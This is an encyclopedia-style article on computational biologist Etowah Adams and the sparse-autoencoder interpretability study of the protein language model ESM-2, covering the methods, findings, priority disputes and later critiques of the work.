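# Etowah Adams: career and research on the interpretability of protein language models

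## Training, doctoral work at Columbia and the start of the protein project

Etowah Adams is a computational biologist who, as of December 2025, was a doctoral student at Columbia University in New York. Adams's best-known work is *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a paper about the inner workings of protein language models, the neural networks that biologists use to predict the structure and function of proteins. The team broke the internal numbers of one such model, ESM-2, into thousands of separate signals. Many of these matched features biologists would recognise, such as a helix or the short tag that sends a protein to the cell nucleus. Adams led the project jointly with Liam Bai, then at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and the senior author was Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia.

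A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each residue (an amino acid in the chain). A protein language model (pLM) processes that string much as a chatbot's model processes text. During training, the model usually sees millions of sequences with some letters hidden and learns to predict them from the rest. It gets no information about the proteins' shape or function, yet it develops internal representations that help to predict both. Adams and colleagues studied ESM-2, a pLM from researchers at Meta that comes in several sizes. They used the version with 650 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training.

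Mechanistic interpretability means explaining a network's behaviour through its internal parts and computations. Single neurons are a poor guide to that behaviour, although they are the obvious parts to start with. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) examined a much smaller ESM-2, with 320 neurons in each layer, and found at most 46 per layer that clearly matched a known biological concept. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

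A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to separate those concepts. It converts the model's list of numbers for one residue into a much longer list with only a few non-zero entries, then reconstructs the original from those few. Simon and Zou went from 320 numbers to 10,240. Adams and colleagues call an entry in the longer list a latent and reserve "feature" for the concept it seems to represent. The training doesn't require latents to be meaningful to people, but researchers have found that many are. Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 latents per layer that matched known biological concepts. When they trained SAEs on a version of the model with scrambled weights, the latents could still identify individual amino acids but matched none of the biological concepts. The biological matches in the intact model therefore depended on what ESM-2 had learned.

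### From Yale to Columbia

Adams has made little of their career public. On the social network Bluesky, Adams (2025) describes themselves as a PhD student at Columbia, previously at Harvard Medical School, Ginkgo and Yale, but gives no degrees, job titles or dates. If the list runs backwards in time, as such lists usually do, Adams went from Yale to Ginkgo, then to Harvard Medical School and Columbia. Adams may have taken a first degree at Yale and then held jobs at Ginkgo and Harvard Medical School, but this is a guess. Columbia was still listed as current in December 2025.

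The paper also gives Adams's department, Systems Biology, and names Adams as the corresponding author. It lists Bai at Ginkgo's Boston office, so Adams and Bai may have met there. However, Adams gives no dates for their time at the company, and neither the profile nor the paper describes how the collaboration began.

AlQuraishi belongs to the same Columbia department, where his group applies machine learning to proteins. A grant from the US National Institutes of Health supported him and his co-author Minji Lee. He also sits on the scientific advisory boards of four companies (Cyrus Biotechnology, Deep Forest Sciences, Nabla Bio and Oracle Therapeutics), which Adams and colleagues declare as a competing interest. The research is also linked to drug development, since one of the paper's tests concerns the hamster cells that manufacturers use to produce protein drugs.

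Interpretability seems to have been a new direction for the team. When the paper came out, Adams reshared a post, evidently by one of the co-authors, that introduced it as "our first foray". The post also explained why the team chose proteins. Molecular biologists have spent decades developing their own explanations of how cellular mechanisms work, so researchers can compare what a network has learned with what people already know. The writer thought that image recognition and ordinary language offer no comparable standard.

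Adams and colleagues give a second, contrasting reason, which is that people understand natural language intuitively but not protein sequences. A feature inside a chatbot's model will mostly be something its examiners could have named beforehand, whereas a feature inside a pLM might be a pattern that biologists have not noticed yet. The team describes this hope as "studying the model to study the biology". The two reasons are compatible but call for different evidence. Matching latents to known biology tests the method, while a discovery would have to come from latents that match nothing known.

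### A repository and a hackathon

By 2024 researchers had a rough and somewhat disappointing picture of what pLMs learn. According to Adams and colleagues' survey of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues had concluded that the models store common sequence motifs, and pairs of motifs that touch in the folded chain, rather than learning the physics of proteins. Gordon and colleagues had traced the likelihood that a model assigns to a sequence back to related proteins in its training data. Li and colleagues had tested ESM models of different sizes on a range of practical tasks and found that larger models did better only on the tasks related to structure.

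Adams and colleagues saw that the last of these approaches, testing a model on a task, can only reveal properties that somebody has already thought to label. An SAE produces a list of candidate features first, and researchers name them later. Two groups had shown in the first half of 2024 that this could work on very large models of ordinary language: Gao and colleagues on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Templeton and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

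The first dated record of the protein project is its code repository, *InterProt* (2024), which is hosted under Adams's GitHub account and dates from 30 August 2024. Adams and colleagues thank a hackathon called Evolved 2024 for computing resources for "an earlier version of this project", and five people for feedback and support during the event. One of the five is Zeming Lin, first author of the paper that introduced ESM-2.

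Shah (2024) reports in *EVOLVED 2024*, an account written with the venture capital firm Lux Capital, that more than 200 machine learning researchers, software engineers and computational biologists attended Evolved, double the year before. Sponsors including Modal, AWS and NVIDIA provided about $300,000 in computing, prizes and access to their software. Teams also had early access to ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters from the company EvolutionaryScale. The event's stated purpose was to give engineers the data, models and computing power that few people have outside a large biotechnology company. Such support matters to a project like this one because training an SAE requires running the protein model on many sequences (a million in the published version) and repeating the work for every layer of interest.

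It is unclear how much the hackathon contributed to the project, or how much of the "earlier version" survived into the paper. Shah dates the hackathon only to the fall, and the repository goes back to the last days of August, so the code may be older than the event, or the team may have set up the repository with the event in mind. Shah singles out four other projects for praise, which dealt with gene-delivery proteins, the identification of chemicals by mass spectrometry, the design of DNA promoters, and lab-grown brain tissue for drug screening. The acknowledgement does show that some form of the work existed by the fall of 2024 and that it ran at least partly on borrowed computing.

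### Who did what

Bai had been writing about protein models for at least a year before that. *How to represent a protein sequence* (Bai, 2023) covered the ideas behind ESM-2, including masked language modelling (the fill-in-the-blank training described above) and the analysis of attention, the mechanism by which these networks relate one residue to another. A companion essay covered an older approach, in which researchers line up related sequences and look for pairs of positions that change together during evolution, a sign that the two residues may touch in the folded protein.

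Adams and Bai share first authorship. According to the paper, they both trained the SAEs, built the InterProt visualizer (a website that displays latents on protein sequences and structures), interpreted what it displayed and wrote the manuscript. Adams led the characterization of features, which meant sorting latents by their activation pattern and by how closely they track a single protein family. Bai led the probing experiments, which used simple linear models to identify latents that help predict a property such as heat stability.

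The other two authors, Lee and Yiyang Yu, were in AlQuraishi's department. Lee wrote the code for steering and ran the steering experiments on latents tied to particular protein families. In steering, a researcher sets a latent to a chosen value and observes how the model's output changes. Yu contributed to the training code. AlQuraishi, who must be the "M.Q." in the contributions statement, gave feedback on the experiments and the manuscript.

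The code supports the idea that the project was a joint effort. The *InterProt* repository is in Adams's GitHub account, but the trained SAEs are in Bai's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Bai's GitHub account holds the two small services that let visitors to the website run an SAE on their own sequences or steer the model. The tool is therefore not Adams's work alone, even though the repository is at Adams's address. By the end of March 2025, 99 GitHub users had starred the repository and six had copied it. That is a respectable number of stars for a specialist research tool, though stars measure interest and not use.

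The acknowledgements include people outside Columbia. Adams and colleagues thank Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher in the interpretability of language models, and Elana Pearl for discussions about understanding and analysing latents. Pearl is probably Elana Simon of *InterPLM*, because that project's code is under the account name "ElanaPearl". If so, Simon and Adams's group, whose papers were the two earliest in this small field, were in touch by February 2025 at the latest.

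In the first preprint, the team also thanked James Michael Krieger, Daniel Saltzberg, Diego del Alamo and other users of Twitter/X for helping to work out what individual latents stood for, so it must have shown some of them in public before the paper existed. This was sensible, because deciding that a latent marks, say, the start of a buried helix requires a good knowledge of protein structure, and no one knows every protein family.

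### Publication, and who was first

The preprint appeared on 8 February 2025 on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Adams announced it on Bluesky two days later with the question "Can we learn protein biology from a language model?" About four hours before the announcement, another user had posted that the preprint "might be the best paper" on applying SAEs to protein language models, and Adams reshared that post.

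Adams and colleagues then presented the work as a poster at Learning Meaningful Representations of Life, a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025. A later version of the preprint of *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* is dated 18 June. On 16 July they presented the paper at ICML, one of the field's main conferences, as a "spotlight" poster, a label the organisers give to a small share of accepted papers. The paper appears on pages 460 to 476 of volume 267 of the conference proceedings. Its abstract there differs from the one in the February preprint only by a comma, so the headline claims did not change during peer review.

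A month after ICML, MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* made a competing claim. It described a sparse autoencoder study by Onkar Gujral, Bonnie Berger and colleagues, just published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, as "the first to use this algorithm on protein language models".

On the public dates, that is wrong. Simon and Zou posted their preprint in November 2024, nine months before the MIT study, and Adams and colleagues followed in February 2025. *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), also from February, describes an SAE for the smallest ESM-2 and cites both papers. A month later, *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended the method to the version with 3 billion parameters. The MIT claim is also wrong if only peer-reviewed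 publications count, because the ICML paper came out in July and the MIT study in August.

This does not mean that Berger's group copied anyone, since papers can spend months in review and a publication date does not show when the work began. The biophysicist James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, who had no part in the work, gave Lius a fairer description in *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, calling it "among the first in a group of similar papers". The MIT team used Anthropic's Claude to describe what the latents detect, as Simon and Zou had done earlier. More distinctively, it applied transcoders, a variant of the SAE used to trace how information changes from one layer of the network to the next. Neither *InterPLM* nor the Columbia paper has an equivalent.

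Adams and colleagues do not claim to have been first. They call Simon and Zou's work "concurrent" and, a few lines later, write that their own "builds on this foundation". Both could be true if the team was well under way when *InterPLM* appeared and then shaped its paper around what Simon and Zou had left undone. The differences they list would fit that: a model some eighty times larger, another way of training the SAEs, and more attention to evolution and scientific discovery. Simon and Zou published first, but Adams had opened the InterProt repository at least two months earlier. The date alone does not show that anyone had trained an SAE by then.

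## How Adams and colleagues found and sorted features in ESM-2

Adams and colleagues took their data from ESM-2's residual stream, the list of numbers that the network carries from layer to layer for each residue. In the 650-million-parameter version, the list has 1,280 numbers, and each of the 33 layers updates it. The team trained a separate SAE for each layer it studied and released SAEs for every fourth layer from 4 to 32.

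The training set was 1 million random proteins from UniRef50, a public collection that keeps one representative of each group of similar sequences. All were shorter than 1,022 residues, presumably because ESM-2 accepts at most 1,024 positions and uses two for its own markers.

### The autoencoder

Two formulas define the SAE, one for the encoder that produces the latents and one for the decoder that reconstructs the input:

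z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The input x is the list of 1,280 numbers for one residue. The baseline b_pre is another list of 1,280 numbers, which the SAE learns during training. The encoder subtracts the baseline from x and the decoder adds it back, so the latents only have to represent how this residue differs from the baseline. W_enc is a grid of weights with one row of 1,280 for each latent, and multiplying it by x − b_pre gives each latent a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives z. W_dec holds a pattern of 1,280 numbers for each latent. The decoder multiplies each active latent's pattern by its score, then adds the results and the baseline together to get the reconstruction x̂.

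The team usually used an SAE with 4,096 latents and a k of 64. It turned a residue's 1,280 numbers into 4,096, of which 64 (about 1.6%) were non-zero. The next residue can have a different 64. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss L = ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the reconstructed ones.

Simon and Zou had instead kept their latents sparse by adding a penalty to the loss that grows with the total activation (an L1 penalty). The number of active latents then varies, and the researcher has to find a good penalty by trial and error. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer with different penalties and learning rates. With TopK, the researcher sets the number of active latents directly by choosing k. Adams and colleagues also preferred TopK because it reconstructs the input better than other techniques at the same sparsity. The SAEs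 in *InterPLM* have 32 latents for every number in the residual stream and those in the Columbia paper have 3.2, so it makes little sense to compare their feature counts directly.

The better reconstruction may come with more feature absorption, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose, to invent an example, that an SAE has one latent for helices in general and another for a particular helix in one enzyme family. Whenever the specific latent is active, the general one adds little information but still takes up one of the 64 places. Training therefore favours an SAE in which the general latent stays off for that family and the specific latent's pattern includes the information "helix". Somebody who inspects the general latent will think it marks helices, but it will stay off for some of them for reasons that are hard to explain.

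Good reconstruction also does not guarantee a useful SAE. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested more than 200 SAEs trained on ordinary language models and found that better scores on the usual proxy measures did not reliably lead to better results in practical tasks.

### Reading a latent in InterProt

To find out what a latent represents, Adams and colleagues looked at the proteins that activate it most strongly. Their InterProt website aligns these proteins' sequences and colours their three-dimensional structures by activation strength. If the colour always falls on the same kind of place, someone who knows proteins can propose a name for the latent.

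Many latents matched things a biologist would notice, such as helices, short conserved motifs, whole domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit), bonds between two cysteines, and the direction in which a residue's side chain points. Others were surprisingly narrow. The team found several helix latents that depend on context, rather than a single latent for all helices. One activates at the start of a helix, one only when the helix is buried inside the protein, and one only when the helix reaches a certain length. Another latent activates on a single amino acid, asparagine, but only in disordered regions, which have no fixed shape.

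The rest of the analysis builds on the contrast between latents specific to one protein family and latents that activate across many, which two of the examples show. One latent activates strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that bacteria use to destroy penicillin and related drugs, and only marginally on similar helices in other proteins. Another activates on disordered regions in proteins from many families.

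Examples can mislead because a team naturally shows its clearest cases, so for the final version of the paper the team ran a blinded comparison in which human raters judged latents alongside ESM-2's own neurons. The raters found roughly 80% of the latents interpretable and very few of the neurons. This is good evidence that the latents are easier to interpret, but weaker evidence that the interpretations are correct. A rater can find a convincing pattern in a latent's top proteins without seeing the weaker activations, where the latent may respond to something else.

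The labels on the website also cover only a small part of the latents. In October 2025, a reader commenting on the preprint through the annotation service Hypothesis (2025) praised InterProt but wondered why so few latents had "interesting" labels such as "alpha helix". The reader suggested that either biologists do not know enough about protein structure to recognise the rest, or most latents represent simpler things, such as single residues, that nobody finds worth labelling.

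### Sorting by pattern and by family

Each layer has thousands of latents, too many to inspect by eye, so Adams and colleagues wrote two sets of rules to sort them automatically. The first set is based only on where along the protein chain a latent activates. It measures the length of the stretch of neighbouring residues with the highest activation in each protein, then takes the median across proteins.

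| Activation pattern | Rule |
|---|---|
| Point | Median length of 1 residue |
| Periodic | More than 10 active stretches per protein, with a median length below 10 for the strongest; over half of the gaps between activations have one of the same two lengths |
| Short motif | Median length above 1 and below 20 |
| Medium motif | Median length from 20 to 49 |
| Long motif | Median length from 50 to 299 |
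| Whole | Active on more than 80% of the sequence on average |

The motif categories also require an average coverage below 80%. A latent that never activates on the test proteins counts as dead, one that activates on fewer than five has too little data, and one that fits no rule goes into "other". The cut-offs are conventions, so a latent with a median of 19 residues is more similar to one with a median of 20 than their separate categories suggest.

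The second scheme measures family specificity, which is how well a single latent predicts that a protein belongs to a particular family. The team took proteins from Swiss-Prot, a database that experts curate by hand, and families from InterPro. They grouped the sequences at 30% identity to remove redundant relatives, then split them at random into training and test sets. For each latent, they found the protein with the highest activation and looked up its family. They then tried nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9 of the normalised activation, and kept the one that best separated family members from other proteins.

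"Best" here means the highest F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the selected proteins that belong to the family) with recall (the share of the family that the latent selects). The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a family has 50 members in the data, and at a threshold of 0.5 the latent selects 48 proteins, of which 40 are members. Precision is 40/48 = 0.83, recall is 40/50 = 0.80, and F1 is 0.82. At a threshold of 0.2, it might select 100 proteins, including 48 members, and F1 would drop to 0.64 because more than half of the selected proteins are not in the family. At 0.8, it might select only 20 proteins, all of them members, and F1 would be 0.57 because it misses most of the family. The procedure would therefore choose 0.5. If the F1 score on the test proteins is also above 0.7, the latent counts as family-specific.

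The rule tests each latent against only one family, that of the protein that activates it most strongly. If that protein is an outlier, the latent will fail even if it tracks another family well. A latent that covers two related families can fail too. But a latent can pass because it detects a short motif found in nearly all members of one family and few other proteins. "Family-specific" therefore describes when a latent activates, but not what in the protein triggers it.

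Simon and Zou started from known biology. They took Swiss-Prot's annotations of binding sites, domains and other concepts and searched for latents that activate in the same places. This needs an adjusted F1 score, because a latent may respond to only three key residues in a domain of 100, which would ordinarily give it a recall of 3%. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, which uses the same method, explains that precision is calculated over single residues and recall over whole domains.

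Annotation matching shows more exactly what a latent marks and where. The family score is coarser because it applies to the whole protein, but it allowed Adams and colleagues to say that ESM-2 represents a protein through a mixture of generic and family-specific features. Both methods depend on existing catalogues. Only sorting by activation pattern also works for a latent that matches nothing known, but it reveals little about what the latent means. To look for that meaning, Adams and colleagues turned to predicting protein properties.

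### What changes with the settings

The number of family-specific latents depends on how the researcher sets k, the number of latents that can be active at once, and the width of the SAE. In SAEs with about 8,000 latents at layer 24, a lower k gave more family-specific latents. A wider SAE also gave more at the same layer with k fixed at 64, but the mix of activation patterns stayed much the same, although Adams and colleagues had expected it to change. They suggest that when few latents can be active, recording a protein's family helps the reconstruction most.

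Absorption could also explain part of the rise in family-specific latents. When fewer latents can be active at once, an SAE gains more by representing "helix" and "beta-lactamase" with one latent instead of two, and a wider SAE has room for more such combinations. That part of the rise would come from the SAE and would occur even if ESM-2 stored the two facts separately. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The reader who commented in October 2025 raised a similar concern, asking how large the reconstruction errors were and at what point the results describe the SAE more than ESM-2.

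The comparison between layers is more reliable because the team kept the width at 4,096 and k at 64. Family-specific latents were most common in certain early-to-middle layers and became less common towards the end. Earlier layers also had more latents that activate over long stretches, while later layers had more short activations. Adams and colleagues think this may be because the last layers specialise in the model's task of predicting individual amino acids.

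### One latent, one concept?

The approach is most useful if each latent stands for a single concept. In response to doubts about whether they do, *ProtSAE* (2025) describes an SAE that uses annotations and knowledge about proteins during training, not only afterwards, to tie latents to separate concepts. It does this partly by forcing certain latents to activate, and it rescales features to keep the reconstruction accurate.

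This may well give cleaner latents, and it has no drawback for a biologist who wants a reliable detector of known binding sites. But annotations can't guide a latent towards the unknown mechanisms that Adams and colleagues hoped to find.

The opposite problem, one concept spread over several latents, also occurs. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) trained a diffusion model, which makes no assumption of sparsity, on ESM-2's internal numbers. They compared how well single units of this model and single SAE latents detect 110 Swiss-Prot concepts. On the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the best unit of their model reached an average AUC of 0.932 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), against 0.872 for the best SAE latent. When they combined up to 20 latents, the SAE caught up on 101 of the 105 concepts where its best single latent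 had done worse, so it did contain the information, spread over several latents.

In the same comparison, single entries of the raw residual stream also scored 0.872, so by this measure the SAE had no advantage over the activations it was supposed to disentangle. Hinjos and Urcelay used the SAEs from *InterPLM* and only one layer, so the result doesn't transfer directly to Adams's. AUC also puts SAEs at something of a disadvantage, because it rewards a unit that ranks all residues, and a sparse latent is zero on most of them. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that an SAE neatly assigns one latent to each concept.

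### The steering test

A latent that activates on beta-lactamases might correlate with the family without affecting what ESM-2 predicts. Adams and colleagues tested this by steering. For each family-specific latent, they took the proteins that activate it most, searched for relatives and aligned those from the same InterPro family to find the positions where evolution has kept the same amino acid. They then set the latent to 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 4 times its maximum activation, ran the rest of ESM-2 and counted how many residues in the predicted sequence stayed the same. The conserved positions changed least, and the team concluded that the steered sequence "retains awareness of family-level conservation".

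This result in the February preprint is based on an average over 168 latents. The team included a latent only if more than 20% of residues stayed unchanged at the lowest steering setting, 0.5, so it selected latents by the same outcome it was averaging. It didn't report how many latents it excluded for changing nearly the whole sequence. The result therefore describes how steering works when it leaves a fair part of the protein intact, but not how often that happens. The average share of unchanged residues is also higher than it would be across all family-specific latents.

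A simpler explanation might also account for the result: ESM-2 is usually most certain about conserved positions, so almost any disturbance could leave them unchanged. In the final paper's comparison, random latents altered more residues than family-specific ones did, especially at conserved positions. This is some evidence against the simpler explanation, provided that both groups had to pass the same cut-off. The team also continued the computation from the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error, rather than the latent, may have caused some of the changes.

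Raising a latent in a protein that already belongs to the family is also a fairly easy test. Creating a feature in a protein that lacks it is harder, and the evidence that steering can do this is mixed. *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* reports success in steering the smallest ESM-2 towards zinc fingers, small domains that fold around a zinc ion. Hinjos and Urcelay tried the same model with an *InterPLM* latent that detected zinc fingers very well (F1 of 0.907) but never produced a zinc finger. Of the four structures they attempted, only helices improved consistently. They point out that a helix depends on residues close together in the chain, while the other structures need distant residues to fit each other.

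*Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) similarly found that latents that predict a concept well don't always steer the model toward it. Some latents that correlated with the gene an antibody comes from only marked conserved positions. So a latent with a high F1 score in Adams's family test may not help a designer make a new member of that family.

### Whether ESM-2 uses the features

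The best evidence that Adams's latents take part in ESM-2's computations came from another group. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (August 2025), Nainani, Reimer and colleagues ran causal experiments on the SAEs that Adams and colleagues had released. They tested contact prediction, the task of identifying pairs of residues that touch in the folded protein.

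The researchers prepared two nearly identical inputs for each of two proteins, with most of the sequence hidden. In the bacterial enzyme MetXA, revealing two more residues raised the score for recovering the contacts from 0.02 to 0.58. The researchers then ran the better input, replaced one latent at one position with its value from the worse input, and checked whether the score fell. They ranked all the latents this way and looked for the smallest set that would keep 70% of the better score. They needed 2,401 combinations of latent and position for MetXA, or 0.022% of the total, and 1,801 for the other protein, TOP2.

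Among these, the layer 4 latents with a recognisable role mostly responded to very short patterns. One activates two positions before an isoleucine. In layers 8 to 16 the team found latents for whole domains, and further interventions showed that these depend on the earlier short-pattern latents. Of 23 proposed matches between a latent and a domain, 18 held up across a large sample of other proteins, with an AUC of at least 0.95. The interventions provide much stronger evidence than a correlation between a latent and a protein family, although they cover one task and two proteins.

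The experiment also shows that a latent Adams's test would assign to one family can have much of its effect in proteins outside that family, at activations too weak to appear among its top examples. For MetXA, in layer 8, latents for the protein's own type of domain accounted for about a tenth of the effect that the SAE could explain. Latents that normally mark domains MetXA lacks accounted for about two fifths. Nainani and colleagues suggest this may be because ESM-2 compares the protein with related folds.

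Their results also partly answer the question about reconstruction error. In TOP2, they set every latent in layer 8 to its value from the worse input and kept only the part of the signal that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The score was still 0.59, compared with 0.86 for the intact run, so much of what mattered for that protein and layer was outside the latents.

### Larger models

Adams and colleagues list using only one size of ESM-2 as a limitation. Nithin Parsan and two co-authors studied the version with 3 billion parameters, which supplies the input for the structure predictor ESMFold. They report in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* that 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts had a latent with an F1 above 0.5, compared with only 72 to 95 for SAEs of the same width and sparsity on the smallest ESM-2. ESMFold's average error on 17 test proteins rose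 only from 2.9 to 3.2 ångströms when it used the SAE's reconstruction of one layer instead of the layer itself. An SAE can therefore preserve most of what a structure predictor needs, which makes the poor result for TOP2 look less like a general failure.

The approach thus works on a larger model, but Parsan's team did not repeat Adams's family test. One reader of the preprint by Adams and colleagues asked whether general latents split into family-specific ones as models grow, which would fit other signs that the largest models overfit to particular families. The biggest gain in the 3-billion-parameter model was in domains, where coverage rose from between 20% and 28% to about 76%. This gain would be expected if latents split in that way, but also if the larger model represents more domains.

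*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an SAE from January 2026 for a protein model with 6 billion parameters, about nine times the size of the one Adams studied. The SAE has 16,384 latents and, like Adams's, keeps 64 of them active at each residue. Its activations for 6.8 billion proteins are public, so anyone with enough computing power could now run the family test on this larger model.

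## Linking the features to protein properties and to possible discoveries

A latent with a clear pattern is of little use to a biologist until someone connects it to a property that a laboratory can measure, such as where a protein goes in the cell or how much heat it withstands. Adams and colleagues hope to learn biology from the model, and they need such connections to do so. Comparing latents with known concepts cannot provide these connections for a mechanism that nobody has described.

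Adams and colleagues therefore added a method that needs only measurements of a property, with no explanation for it. They trained linear probes, simple models that predict a property of a protein from its latents, and then inspected the latents with the largest weights.

### How the probes work

An SAE produces a separate set of latents for each residue, whereas a melting temperature belongs to the whole protein. The team bridged the gap by averaging each latent over the length of the protein (mean pooling) and fitting a linear model to the averages:

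z̄_j = (z_1j + z_2j + … + z_nj) / n

ŷ = w_1 z̄_1 + w_2 z̄_2 + … + w_m z̄_m + c

Here z_ij is the activation of latent j at residue i, n is the number of residues, m is the number of latents and c is a constant. Training sets the weights w. For melting temperature, ŷ is the predicted value. For a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a protein is found in the nucleus or elsewhere, logistic regression converts ŷ into a probability. The team tried a range of penalties on large weights and kept the one that worked best on a separate validation set.

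The four tasks differ in size and difficulty:

| Task | Data | Prediction | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure | TAPE benchmark | Helix, strand or other, for each residue | Accuracy |
| Subcellular location | Eukaryotic proteins from the UniProt database | Compartment of the cell | Accuracy |
| Thermostability | 48,000 proteins from 13 species | Melting temperature | Spearman's rank correlation |
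| Expression in hamster cells | 2,165 human secreted proteins | Whether the cells produce the protein | Accuracy |

Secondary structure needs no averaging because every residue has its own label. In all four tasks the team kept similar sequences out of the test set, so a probe could not do well just by matching a protein to a close relative.

Probes on SAE latents performed about as well as probes on ESM-2's activations across all the layers tested, and better in most layers at predicting secondary structure. The team attributes this improvement to the many latents for helices, strands and disordered regions, although SAE probes also have more inputs (4,096 versus 1,280). For the other three tasks, the SAE's advantage is that people can interpret the results.

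A latent's contribution to a prediction is its weight multiplied by its average activation, so a latent with a very large weight may still matter for only a few proteins. And if two latents usually activate together, the fit can divide the weight between them somewhat arbitrarily. The ranking is therefore best treated as a list of candidates to inspect.

For secondary structure, the top five helix latents in layer 16 activate almost exclusively on helices. The probes also helped explain why early layers do worse. In layer 4, the top latent for helices activates on proline, an amino acid that often appears at the ends of helices because it disrupts their hydrogen bonds. The top latent for disorder activates at the start of the chain, where many proteins are disordered. Both latents respond to features that only correlate with the property being predicted, and the team found no general helix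 latent that early in the network.

Some protein properties are easier to detect from a single latent than others. Hinjos and Urcelay, using the *InterPLM* SAEs on the same size of ESM-2, found that the best single latent for helices reached an AUC of only 0.553, barely above chance, while the best for the tag that sends proteins to mitochondria reached 0.950. A probe can combine many narrow helix latents, but a researcher trying to identify a mechanism from one latent is more likely to succeed with a short, distinctive tag.

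### The nuclear localization signal

The best example in the paper is such a tag, the nuclear localization signal. Cells make most proteins outside the nucleus, and many of those that belong inside carry this short stretch of sequence, which engages the cell's import machinery. When the team trained a probe to predict protein location from layer 28, several of the top latents for the nucleus activated on stretches rich in arginine (R) and lysine (K). One of them, L28/2375, activates on a two-part signal that biologists write as R/K(X)10–12KRXK.

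The pattern is one arginine or lysine, then 10 to 12 residues of any kind (X), then lysine, arginine, any residue and another lysine. The invented sequence KAAGSTPEDSLKRSK fits, with ten residues between the two parts. L28/2375 activates strongly at both ends of the pattern, with linkers of different lengths.

The SAE processes one residue at a time, so if L28/2375 depends on both halves, ESM-2 must have combined them by layer 28. However, a latent for any cluster of R and K would also activate at both ends. Changing one end of the signal and checking whether the activation at the other end falls would distinguish these possibilities. Anyone can try this on the InterProt website, which accepts users' own sequences.

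If nobody had known about nuclear localization signals, a researcher would still have had a list of proteins with their locations, a latent that strongly predicted "nucleus", and the residues that activated it. Lining up those residues would have revealed the two-part pattern. The obvious hypothesis would have been that the pattern sends proteins to the nucleus. The researcher could easily have tested this by removing the pattern from a nuclear protein to see whether the protein stayed outside the nucleus, then attaching it to a protein normally found outside to see whether that one went in. Adams and colleagues conclude that the probe would have provided "a strong hypothesis for subsequent validation". They add that many variants of the signal remain unknown, so the method might help find them.

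Such a shortcut would be valuable because, to find a motif by experiment, researchers first have to locate regions that share a function and then align them. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* describes this as slow and laborious, and says the main curated database for eukaryotes had only about 350 motifs as of 2025.

However, a real search would be harder than the nuclear case suggests, because the biology in that case was already known. The team found that the top latents for proteins outside the cell include several for signal peptides, which direct proteins out of the cell. L28/1541 activates where the cell cuts the peptide off, and L28/1470 and L28/1555 activate along its length. But the same list includes L28/2472, which activates only on cuticle proteins, a component of insects' exoskeletons. Cuticle proteins are outside the cell, so the latent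 predicts location well, but it may not reflect how they got there. A researcher who knew nothing about signal peptides could not tell from the weights whether a latent marks a mechanism or just a group of proteins that are found in the same place.

### What averaging hides

Averaging makes short signals harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent for a nuclear signal has an activation of 10 at six residues and zero elsewhere. Its average is 60/120 = 0.5 in a protein of 120 residues, but 60/1,200 = 0.05 in a protein of 1,200. If the probe gives this latent a weight of 4 and the constant is −1, the short protein scores +1 and the long one −0.8. The probe therefore classifies only the short protein as nuclear, although both carry the same signal.

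Background activity makes the problem worse, because a latent with a meaningless activation of 0.1 at half of all residues also averages 0.05, as much as the real signal in the long protein. Taking each latent's maximum instead would give 10 for both proteins, but then one stray activation could count as much as a true signal. Adams and colleagues list averaging among their study's limitations and suggest that other ways of pooling could produce stronger associations. The nuclear signal was strong enough to be detected after averaging, but a rarer or subtler one might not be.

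A property that depends on the whole protein does not have this problem. For example, if a latent activates on every glutamine, its average roughly measures the protein's glutamine content. The team found something close to this for heat stability.

### Thermostability and a slip over glutamine

In layer 24, the latents with the most positive weights for melting temperature correspond to arginine, tyrosine and leucine, and those with the most negative weights correspond to glutamine, aspartic acid and threonine. The probe is in effect counting amino acids. Adams and colleagues think this explains why Li and colleagues found that larger protein models are no better at predicting thermostability, since a small model can count amino acids as well as a large one.

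Layer 8's most positive latent, L8/2064, is a more physical candidate because it activates mainly on hydrophobic residues in the protein's core, which help hold the fold together. The layer's most negative latent activates on glutamine.

In the thread announcing the preprint, Adams (2025) instead named glutamate, "an amino acid linked to instability", almost certainly by mistake. The preprint gives both the name glutamine and the letter Q, and cites earlier work linking a lack of glutamine to heat stability. Deep Paper, a website that summarises research papers, also gives glutamine (Q) in its account of the final version. The names are easy to confuse, but glutamate (E) is a different amino acid, with a negative charge that glutamine lacks. The mistake matters because proteins from heat-loving organisms tend to contain more glutamate than other proteins do.

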